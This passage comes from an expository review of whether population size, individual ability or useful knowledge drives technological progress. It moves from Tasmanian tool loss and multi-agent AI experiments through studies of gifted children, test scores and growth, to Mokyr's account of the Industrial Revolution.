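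These thresholds are illustrative, because nobody had measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real tool. Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate both by having people learn to make the tools.

### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich designed the model to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

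The Tasmanians also seem to have lost tools and practices that their ancestors had. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, and Europeans reported that the Tasmanians refused to eat fish. Their stone tools got somewhat better, as the model would predict if stone tools were easier to copy. Henrich estimates that the population of about 4,000 at the time of European contact included roughly 800 learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise it.

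Henrich doubts that the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, in a colder but otherwise similar climate, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were more numerous and had kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

Archaeologists have disputed both the history and the model. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a bone and grinding the end, yet the Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If so, the model predicts the wrong losses. The fishing is also in doubt, since Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs.

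Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if they learn *only* from their parents. Henrich had considered the case where people copy the best person some of the time and their parents the rest. He found that this slows the change in skill but leaves the threshold where it was. However, that result depends on children losing no skill, on average, when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as other learners do, a rough calculation with half of all learning from parents and $\alpha/\beta$ at 7 puts the threshold in the hundreds of thousands instead of 616. That is far more people than Tasmania ever had, so the objection seems serious.

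Evidence from the Pacific fits the model better. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing equipment of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted both tools and working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which is at least consistent with tool numbers growing with the logarithm of population. But the sample is small and the pattern is loose. Yap had 43 kinds of tool with under 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000.

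A study of 40 small farming and herding societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. Studies of hunter-gatherers mostly haven't found this link. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, and only the Pacific study and the one on food producers supported an effect of population. Four others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, presumably because people need better equipment where a failed hunt could mean starvation. Larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice, so even the two positive results could have a different cause from the one Henrich proposed.

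Laboratory results conflict too. In a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues, groups of 2 to 16 people played a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the design of a complicated fishing net. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances increased over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's work. Those who saw more had better planes available to copy, but apparently couldn't keep track of them all.

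Population size therefore looks like one influence among several. Tasmania is a weaker example than its fame suggests, but the broader case for cumulative culture doesn't depend on it. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks because the people who knew how to build them died. A group of any size could lose a skill this way if few enough people had it.

A society that preserves its knowledge does not necessarily keep adding to it. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated societies in which both technology and the problems people wanted to solve could change. Most ran out of resources and stalled. Growth continued without limit only in rare cases, when new problems kept appearing and technology kept up with them. The model has no individual people in it, so it offers little evidence about individual ability, but it suggests that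 progress of the modern kind needs more than copying existing knowledge well.

### Do groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that past leaps in intelligence were social. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do what no member could do alone. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and think the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself is "almost certainly wrong".

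Their argument is strong for writing and bureaucracy, which arrived long after human brains had reached their present size. But they go too far in saying that *no* earlier leap was an upgrade to individual minds, because human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. They also write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Even if every past leap had been social, the next one might not be, because engineers can enlarge an AI model directly, which nobody could do to a human brain.

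Experiments can test whether groups of language models build on each other's work. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 agents in a simulated world where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 time steps. The agents could leave notes that remained after they died. Some left maps of food or rules for sharing energy, and later agents revised and combined these. The longest chains of notes, in which each note drew on an earlier one, averaged 175 steps in the main version. The chains stayed short in a version where agents could write notes but not see them.

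It is less clear that the notes contained useful knowledge. Another AI model, which also traced the chains, judged that most of the notes added nothing new and only about 0.2% were highly novel. The populations that couldn't read notes also survived longer, for about 2,250 time steps on average against about 1,670 for those that could. The researchers suggest that having less to read made the agents' task easier. But the agents ran on a small model, well behind the best ones of 2026, and better agents might make better use of what they read.

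Zhuang (2025) got clearer gains in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* by giving the group a way to reject errors. In the POLIS system, four small language models solve problems separately and check each other's answers. An answer enters the shared memory only if every other model accepts it, and all the models then train on the best of these answers. Over repeated rounds, their average scores on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points.

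Zhuang also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original models, before any training | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without training on the shared answers | 45.5% |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8% |

Sharing answers helped only when checking stopped wrong ones from spreading. Without checking, the models ended up worse than they had started. The best methods for training each model alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement, so less of the gain came from sharing than the full figures suggest. Mathematics also suits this system unusually well, because models can often check an answer more easily than they can find it. Checking whether a new drug works requires a trial, even if many models agree that it should work.

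Machine discoveries can also enter human culture. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had people earn points by choosing routes through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. In groups with only human players, one person out of 600 discovered it. A learning program found it in under five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six.

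The experimenters then set up 15 mixed groups, each with three of these programs and five people in its first generation. Four more generations followed, all human, and each player chose an earlier player to learn from. People in the last generation still used the strategy in nine groups, but it died out in the other six. The task was an easy case for passing on a strategy, because the experimenters had designed it so that people would rarely find the strategy themselves but could readily learn it and see that it worked better.

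Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists can use its predictions but haven't yet learned from it how to make such predictions themselves. If they lost the program, they would be in much the same position as the Polar Inuit, who remembered the kayak but couldn't build one.

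## Whether more able people and populations produce more progress

The Polar Inuit lost the kayak and later regained it without any change in their ability. But new technologies still have to be invented, and a small minority of people do most of the inventing. If ability largely determines who those people are, a more able population should produce more inventions.

### Inventors and gifted children

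Most Finnish men do military service and take a reasoning test when they enter, usually at about 20. In 2017 the economist Philippe Aghion and three colleagues linked these scores to patent records. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close in age, who share much of their upbringing. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) describes the correlation as relatively weak.

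The same team later studied family background in *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), using records on about 1.45 million Finns born between the 1950s and 1981, of whom 9,844 had a patent. People whose parents had the highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent as those whose parents had the lowest. The gap was much smaller among people whose parents had similar education.

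Educated parents might pass on more talent. To test this, the researchers used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Living near a university makes a degree more likely but shouldn't by itself make anyone's children cleverer. Parents' degrees still had a large effect on whether their children became inventors, and the result was similar for the men with test scores. The effect became much weaker after Finland replaced its selective schools with comprehensive ones in the 1970s, so the old schools had apparently held back some able children.

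Ability also can't fully explain who patents inventions. Only 1.2% of the Finnish men had a patent, so even if every inventor came from the top tenth in ability, nearly 90% of that group would never have patented anything. Among women the share was 0.15%, and differences in ability are very unlikely to explain this eightfold gap.

American psychologists have followed a much more select group in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006), written by the study's directors, describes the method. Most participants were 12- or 13-year-olds who had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. They then took the SAT, a university admission test meant for students four or five years older. The SAT can separate exceptionally able children from able ones, while an ordinary test can't because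 both get nearly everything right. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, including a group of graduate students recruited later.

Of the children who scored in the top 1 in 200, 30% earned a doctorate (counting degrees in law and medicine). Of those in the top 1 in 10,000, 50% did. The rate for the United States was about 1%.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, argue that differences in ability matter even within the top 1%. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in that range, into four groups by their scores at age 13. Over 25 years later, about 13% of the top group held a patent, compared with about 5% of the bottom group. The top group also had more doctorates, more scientific publications and more people with very high incomes. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports that, among 1,586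 participants, early mathematics scores predicted patents and publications even for people with the same level of degree, so time spent at university doesn't fully explain the differences.

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed up 1,650 people about four decades after they had scored in the top 1% in mathematics at age 13. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. But only 4.1% had a permanent post at a major research university, and most had gone into other careers.

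The study can't separate the effects of ability from those of other advantages. Able children often have educated parents, and the project gave many participants fast-paced courses that may have helped them. Lubinski and Benbow say that a scientific career takes much more than ability, including strong interests and a willingness to work very long hours. The evidence also extends only to the most able humans, so we can't infer from it whether a machine with much greater ability would get even better results.

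### Equal scores, unequal careers

Talent is easier to separate from opportunity in mathematics. Every year, about 100 countries each send up to six teenagers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they all attempt the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their later doctorates, papers and citations.

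Among contestants from the same country, each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The difference was greatest among the top scorers. Gold medallists who earned a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as other graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes. That estimate is based on very few people, since only about 0.2% of all contestants won the medal.

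Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants with the *same* score from rich and poor countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics doctorate. They produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. (These are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages they would be roughly 29% and 43%.)

Equal scores may not mean equal talent. Contestants from poor countries might train harder because a medal can get them into a good university, in which case their scores would overstate their ability or their interest in mathematics. But rich countries probably have better training camps and materials, which would bias the comparison the other way. Some of the contestants from poor countries who did not become mathematicians may have done valuable work elsewhere, although medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to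 turn up in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

If contestants from poorer countries had published at the rich-country rate, contestants as a group would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations, by the paper's rough estimate. This leaves out teenagers who never entered a contest, and there must be many of them, because high-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants.

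Adding up individual careers would overstate progress, though, because some academic success comes at other academics' expense. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many excellent mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that the newcomers displaced some American mathematicians, because the number of university posts was limited. In a case like that, the arrival of able people raises total output by less than the amount they publish themselves.

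### Test scores and national growth

Economists have therefore looked at whole countries, where gains that one citizen makes at another's expense should cancel out. In the best-known work, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used test scores instead of years of schooling. They argue that earlier research, by counting years, treated a year of school in Peru as if it taught as much as a year in Japan.

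Hanushek and Woessmann (2009), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, used twelve rounds of international tests from 1964 to 2003, which were hard to compare because the organisers had usually designed each test from scratch. Only the United States had taken part every time, and its own long-running national test showed how American pupils' performance had changed, so the economists used American results to put all the tests on one scale. They adjusted the spread of scores using a group of rich countries with fairly stable school systems, then averaged each country's mathematics and science results into a single score.

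They ended up with 50 countries, and fitted an equation of this form:

$$g = a + \gamma T + \beta S + \delta Y + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is a country's average annual growth in income per person from 1960 to 2000, $T$ is its test score, $S$ is average years of schooling in 1960, and $Y$ is income per person in 1960. The equation includes starting income because poor countries can grow quickly by copying what richer ones already do. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of growth that the other terms don't explain.

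Hanushek and Woessmann estimate $\gamma$ in *Education, knowledge capital, and economic growth*. They find that a difference of one standard deviation in scores goes with 2 percentage points more growth a year. One standard deviation is 100 points on the scale of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, so 25 points go with about half a percentage point more growth a year. If two countries start equally rich and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 2.5%, the second is about 22% richer after 40 years.

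The equation accounts for 25% of the variation in growth between countries when it includes only starting income and years of schooling, and 73% when test scores are added. Years of schooling then make almost no difference, which suggests that time in a classroom helps growth only if pupils learn something.

### Do higher scores cause growth?

Growth might raise scores instead, since richer countries can afford better schools. Hanushek and Woessmann reply that extra spending on schools has done little for test results. They also compared scores from tests up to 1984 with growth from 1985 to 2009, which couldn't have caused the earlier scores. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large as before. But in 2017 the education researchers Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye also compared scores with growth in later years and found only a weak relationship. Hanushek and Woessmann's comparison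 covered just 25 countries, so the choice of countries and years could easily explain the different results.

A third factor might also produce both high scores and fast growth. Several East Asian countries had excellent schools, but they also saved and exported heavily. The relationship between scores and growth still holds within world regions as well as between them. When the economists added openness to trade and the security of property rights to the equation, the effect of test scores fell by about a third. That reduction is hard to interpret, because more able or better educated people may build better institutions.

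Three further tests deal with omitted causes in different ways:

- Hanushek and Woessmann used only the part of the score differences that goes with features of school systems, such as final examinations and the relative pay of teachers. The result was about the same. They concede that countries with well-designed schools may also be well run in other respects.
- They looked at immigrants working in the United States, who all face the same economy. Immigrants from high-scoring countries earned more, but only if they had gone to school in their home country. This is good evidence that skills learned at school raise earnings. It says less about national growth, because one worker's higher pay can be partly positional.
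- They compared changes within countries. Where scores improved over time, growth tended to speed up. Only 12 countries, all in the OECD, had enough data for this, and with so few a single unusual country can change the result.

All three point the same way, and it would be odd if better education did nothing for growth. The exact figure of 2 percentage points is much less reliable because it comes from 50 countries that chose to take part in the tests, during one unusual period of history.

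It also isn't clear that $\gamma$ measures cognitive ability. A mathematics test measures reasoning together with what a pupil has learned, and Hanushek and Woessmann treat family, schooling, health and individual ability as separate sources of the skills they measure, which they call "knowledge capital". All their results are consistent with the view that progress comes from the spread of useful knowledge.

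The effect was also larger in countries that were poor in 1960. A poor country can grow for decades by adopting machines and methods invented elsewhere, and educated workers make this easier. Such growth is progress for the people who live there, but it doesn't show that higher scores make the world's best technology advance faster.

### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, so by one measure their populations became much more able within a few decades, and we can look at what followed. The rise is called the *Flynn effect* after the researcher James Flynn, who estimated in 1984 that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Test makers set the average at 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Flynn compared the scores of people who had taken both an old test and a new one. They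 did better on the old one because its makers had set the average using an earlier generation that scored lower.

Genes can't change that fast in a whole population, so the causes must lie in how people live. In Norway, scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't explain it.

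The meaning of the gains is less clear. They can't be taken at face value, because that would imply that a large share of people a century ago were intellectually disabled by today's standards, which they plainly weren't. The biggest gains were on abstract puzzles. Flynn thought schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. He suggested that someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child would say that both are mammals.

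*FLynn-effect and economic growth* (Rindermann and Becker, 2018) tested whether these gains came before economic growth, using data from up to 28 countries and 262 periods between 1909 and 2013. Increases in IQ were most closely related to growth 5 to 15 years later, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 in one analysis and 0.46 to 0.77 in another that looked within 13 countries separately. Comparing a country with its own past removes many fixed differences in culture and politics, but not the effects of things that change over time. A country that builds schools, roads and clinics in one decade may well see test scores rise first and incomes later, even if neither causes the other.

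Swedish data provide evidence that the economy can shape test scores. Santiago Hermo and colleagues, in a column for the economists' network CEPR, describe tests that men took when they enlisted at 18 or 19. Enlistment was compulsory and the tests stayed the same. The average man born in 1975 scored 4.4 percentile points higher in logical reasoning than one born in 1962, but vocabulary scores fell.

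Better food or health should have improved both reasoning and vocabulary. Hermo and colleagues suggest that families and schools were responding to the job market, where reasoning had become more valuable relative to knowledge as computing jobs grew and sales jobs declined. In a survey, parents of younger children were more likely to rate reasoning above knowledge, and school curricula had also shifted toward reasoning. The researchers estimate that changes in what employers paid for explain 37% of the rise in reasoning. That figure depends on their model and covers only 14 years of births, but the fall in vocabulary is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were simply becoming cleverer.

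### National IQ figures

Many claims about intelligence and national wealth rely on tables of average IQ by country. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published the best-known table in 2002, but it is unreliable. They had test results for only 81 of their 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some results came from tiny or plainly unsuitable samples. The figure for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from a few dozen children at a Spanish institution for people with developmental disabilities.

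The choice of samples also biased the results. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. Including them raised the average for sub-Saharan Africa from below 70 to about 80. Wicherts's team doubted that even these scores measured the same thing as European ones, since people who have rarely seen a printed puzzle or taken a timed test can do badly however well they think.

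Even with better sampling, these tables wouldn't explain why countries differ. The Flynn effect produced gaps of 14 points between generations of the same population, so a gap of that size between two countries could come entirely from schooling, health and familiarity with tests. A correlation between the tables and national income therefore can't show that intelligence made some countries rich. The international school tests are much better because they sample pupils systematically, but in poor countries they miss the many teenagers who have left school.

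### From one generation to several centuries

Within a generation, ability helps explain who makes discoveries, and skills probably help explain which countries catch up. Neither result explains why the whole world became richer over three centuries.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, with no lasting acceleration, even though Americans gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. If one standard deviation of ability added 2 percentage points to growth everywhere, that gain should have roughly doubled American growth by the late 1970s.

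One could defend the estimate by noting that gains in school mathematics were smaller than gains on IQ puzzles, or by arguing that discoveries may have become harder to make, so that steady growth required more and more ability. But a simpler explanation is that better skills may raise a country to a higher *level* of income, with fast growth only until it gets there. Forty years of data can't easily distinguish this from permanently faster growth, and Hanushek and Woessmann acknowledge that they can't adequately separate different forms of the relationship.

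The dates are also a problem. Modern growth began in Britain well before 1850, but England made school attendance compulsory only in 1880, and the first modern intelligence test dates from 1905. Average ability could have risen earlier, but there are no test scores to show it. A small number of unusually skilled craftsmen and engineers may have mattered a great deal even if the average person was no more able than before.

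Even the most able people depended on what others already knew. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, trying among other things to learn how one metal could turn into another. He had no way of knowing that gold and lead are different elements and that no furnace can turn one into the other. Antoine Lavoisier published the first modern list of chemical elements in 1789, 62 years after Newton's death.

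## Useful knowledge and the start of sustained growth

Human brains reached their present size about 300,000 years ago and their present shape by about 35,000 years ago. Income per person has grown steadily for only about 200 years, so a theory of modern growth has to include a more recent cause.

The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) uses Sweden and Britain to illustrate the change. From the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, incomes in both countries rose and fell with almost no overall growth, even though the printing press and Newton's laws of motion appeared in Europe during that time. Since the early nineteenth century, many industrial countries have grown by almost 2% a year, which doubles income over a working life.

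Economies had grown earlier, including those of imperial Rome and the medieval Italian cities, whose wealth Mokyr (2003) credits mainly to trade in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*. But war, epidemics or natural disasters ended such episodes within a few generations, as Caprettini (2025) notes in *Nobel Prize in Economics*. Fast growth can't have gone on for long. British income per person was about $4,100 in 1890 (in 1990 prices) and then grew by 1.4% a year. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 300 years, it would have been about $61 in 1590, too little to live on.

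For Mokyr, the main puzzle is why invention continued after the breakthroughs of 1765 to 1790. Engineers went on to improve the new cotton-spinning machines and steam pumps and adapt them to wool, linen and railways, and growth in British income per person rose to about 1.1% a year after 1830. Progress could have levelled off once Europe had these machines and cheap wrought iron, as it did after the inventions of the fifteenth century.

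### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for his answer. He divides useful knowledge into *prescriptive knowledge* of how to do things and *propositional knowledge* about nature, including why techniques work. He calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its *epistemic base*.

A technique can work with almost no epistemic base. People brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, and the students in the wheel experiment made their wheels faster without understanding them better. But with so narrow a base, improvement depends on trial and error, and inventors can waste years on something impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine or making gold by alchemy, as Newton tried to do. A wider base helps them predict which changes are worth trying. If the base stops growing, improvements eventually run out.

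New techniques can widen the base of knowledge by giving scientists better instruments. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, gives the example of Joseph Jackson Lister, whose microscope lens of 1830 removed the blur and false colours that had hidden bacteria and the fine structure of cells.

A small piece of arithmetic, which isn't Mokyr's own, shows why this feedback matters. Suppose each scientific discovery leads on average to $a$ new techniques, and each technique to $b$ further discoveries. One discovery then leads to $ab$ more, those lead to $(ab)^2$ more, and so on. If $ab$ is less than 1, the total is

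$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

When $ab$ is 0.5, one discovery leads to a total of two, counting the original. When $ab$ is 0.9, the total is ten, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. A modest improvement in contact between scientists and craftsmen could therefore turn a burst of invention into lasting growth, even if nobody became more intelligent.

Mokyr thinks knowledge became much easier to access in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. A society "knows" something if at least one member knows it, but that is little help if nobody else can find that person or read what they wrote. Scientists began to publish their methods and results openly, and scientific societies, encyclopedias and technical manuals then made it easier to find out what others knew. More people also came to share Francis Bacon's view that the purpose of studying nature was to improve human life.

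An invention also needs people who can carry out its instructions, which are always incomplete. Mokyr calls this ability *competence* and compares it to playing a Beethoven sonata rather than composing one.

In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr says he expects AI to help science much as earlier instruments did, and calls it "a fabulous RA" (research assistant). He worries more that political institutions will adapt too slowly than that discoveries will run out.

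### From air pressure to the steam engine

In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury. The mercury in the tube sank to a height of about 76 centimetres and stopped, because air pressing on the mercury in the dish held it up. Otto von Guericke then invented a vacuum pump and showed that air pressure could drive a piston into a cylinder emptied of air while a team of men pulled the other way.

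Pumping the air out of a cylinder took at least as much work as the piston then produced. In 1690 Denis Papin, who had worked with air pumps, found a better way. He boiled a little water under a piston and let the steam cool. The steam condensed, leaving a near vacuum, and the outside air pushed the piston down.

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful engine of this kind in about 1712, though historians don't know how much he knew about Papin's work. According to an eighteenth-century account cited in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020), he couldn't get the valves and pump parts right until metalworkers near Birmingham helped him.

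Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder at every stroke. This condensed the steam but also chilled the metal, so much of the next stroke's steam went into heating the cylinder again. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, studied the problem while repairing a model engine in the winter of 1763–64. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Engines with a separate condenser did the same work as an ordinary Newcomen engine with less than half the coal.

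Watt's friend Joseph Black, a chemist, had discovered that steam gives off a great deal of heat when it condenses. Watt later denied that this discovery had suggested the condenser, but said that Black's example had taught him to reason and experiment properly. Mokyr similarly argues that the methods and habits of science mattered earlier than most of its results. He concedes that few inventions before 1800 came directly from a scientific discovery, and that science became decisive for industry only after 1870.

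A good idea also needed skilled workers to build it. Watt's experimental engine of 1768 had a flimsy cylinder that fitted badly. In 1774 he moved to Birmingham, where he could hire better metalworkers, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied accurate cylinders. French theorists knew more than the British about the mechanics of machines, yet Britain built the engines. The steam engine later contributed to science in turn. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from heat, and his answer became a foundation of thermodynamics.

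### French cities and the Encyclopédie

If Mokyr is right, places where more people followed science should have grown faster, but mainly once there was a stream of new technology to adopt. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested this with sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work covering crafts and machines as well as philosophy. One of its publishers kept a secret list of where he sold a cheaper edition, printed in 1777–79. It records 7,081 subscriptions in France. A set cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages, so the buyers were mostly nobles, officials, clergy, merchants and professionals.

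The economists compared 193 cities, using population growth in place of income growth because city-level income figures don't exist. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% on average, and those without by about 30%. Larger cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, but among cities of similar size, those with subscribers still grew substantially faster. Cities with more subscribers per head also grew faster. From 1700 to 1750, before French industry took off, the difference between cities with and without subscribers was small and could have been due to chance.

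Areas with higher literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their marriage certificates, were richer but didn't grow faster. Cities that bought more books of all kinds didn't grow faster either. Data on about 14,000 firms from the 1840s also fit the theory, since firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive only in industries where technology was changing quickly.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer use the subscriptions to locate people interested in science, and don't claim that the books created that interest. Rosenberger later used differences in booksellers' access to the publishers, and found that the encyclopedias themselves also made cities grow.

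Subscribers also had money, which could have built factories regardless of what they read. But areas with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, which suggests that nobles' wealth alone does not explain the growth. The evidence does less to rule out merchants' wealth, which the economists could not measure as directly.

### Mechanics in the English counties

Kelly and colleagues asked why the English textile industry moved from the south to the north between the 1760s and the 1830s. They needed to know where skilled mechanics had been before most of the mills existed. The 1851 census recorded people's ages, occupations and places of birth, so they looked at men in their sixties, most of whom had become apprentices in the 1790s. For each of 41 counties, they calculated the share of these men who were mechanics or toolmakers.

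That share, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explains about 70% of the variation in textile employment in 1831. A county with 1% more mechanics had about 2% more of its men in textiles, and one with 1% higher wages had about 6% fewer. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost the industry to West Yorkshire.

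New mills could have attracted or trained the mechanics, so the researchers used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where skilled metalworkers were plentiful. The mechanical skill predicted by these earlier fees had a similar effect on textiles, though the estimate was less precise. Industrialization probably also increased mechanical skill to some extent. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* reports that counties with more steam engines had more highly skilled mechanics, but no more schooling or literacy.

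Literacy, banks and nearness to coal barely predicted textile employment. The literacy result is weak evidence, because the literacy figures come from convicts and because a sample of 41 counties could easily miss a moderate effect. The French evidence on literacy is better.

Both studies suggest that a small minority with specialised knowledge mattered more to early industry than the average person's education. This is consistent with the modern link between school test scores and growth, because a country that is catching up needs many people who can use existing technology. Nobody tested the mechanics' cognitive ability, so it may have affected who became a mechanic. But they learned the trade through years of work beside a master, and without that training even a clever man couldn't have bored Watt's cylinder.

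### High wages, coal and colonies

The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on incentives to invent. In *Why the industrial revolution was British* (2011), he argues that British wages were very high by international standards and energy was very cheap, so replacing workers with machines and coal was unusually profitable for British firms. Suppose a machine costs 100 a year and saves 20 days of work. It is worth developing at a wage of 8 a day, when it saves 160, but not at a wage of 4, when it saves only 80.

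This can explain why equally clever people elsewhere didn't build the same machines. It also fits the early history of steam, since Newcomen's engines burned so much fuel that they paid best at coal mines, where coal was almost free. As British engineers made machines more efficient, they became worth using in lower-wage countries too.

The essay *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came* points out that a bold version of Allen's argument makes an inventive culture unnecessary, because demand is enough to produce inventions. New technical knowledge would then be a result of prices. Allen doesn't dismiss the growth of science, and the bold version seems wrong. Cheap coal made a steam engine worth inventing, but the knowledge that condensing steam leaves a vacuum didn't come from the price of coal.

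The wage figures are also in dispute. Humphries and Schneider argue that hand spinners earned very little, which would undermine Allen's favourite example, the spinning jenny. Allen (2015), in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution*, replies that women's wages rose around 1700 and made spinning machines much more profitable. In the county study, industry grew where wages were low, which counts against the idea that high local wages drove mechanisation. But a wage that was low for England might still have been high for Europe. Kelly and colleagues answer that English workers were better fed and more productive, so their labour cost no more per unit of output.

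The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that England had no clear lead over China's richest region, the Yangzi Delta, in 1750. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped because it replaced firewood with coal and got cotton and sugar from American plantations worked by enslaved people. He estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland Britain had. China's main coalfields were far from the Delta, and their mines tended to be dry, so miners there had less use for steam pumps.

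Later income estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues put the Delta behind the richest parts of Europe by the early eighteenth century. Coal also supplied only about 20% of Britain's industrial power in 1800, while water supplied about 70%, according to a figure that Kelly and colleagues cite. They still think coal mattered, because counties near coalfields had many more mechanics. Cheap heat had supported metalworking there for centuries, and metalworkers later used their skills to build textile machines.

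Coal and colonies cannot explain the start of sustained growth without useful knowledge. Coal had been in the ground throughout human history, and Spain had a huge American empire but was not the first country to industrialise.

### Political institutions

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, argue that people invest and invent when rulers can't seize the proceeds. In a 2005 paper, they proposed that Atlantic trade enriched English and Dutch merchants, who used their wealth to limit royal power. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled the trade, so the profits strengthened the monarchy instead.

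Korea is perhaps the best example of how much institutions can matter. The North and South had one population and a common history until 1945, but their incomes now differ vastly. Neither inborn ability nor the world's stock of knowledge can explain that difference.

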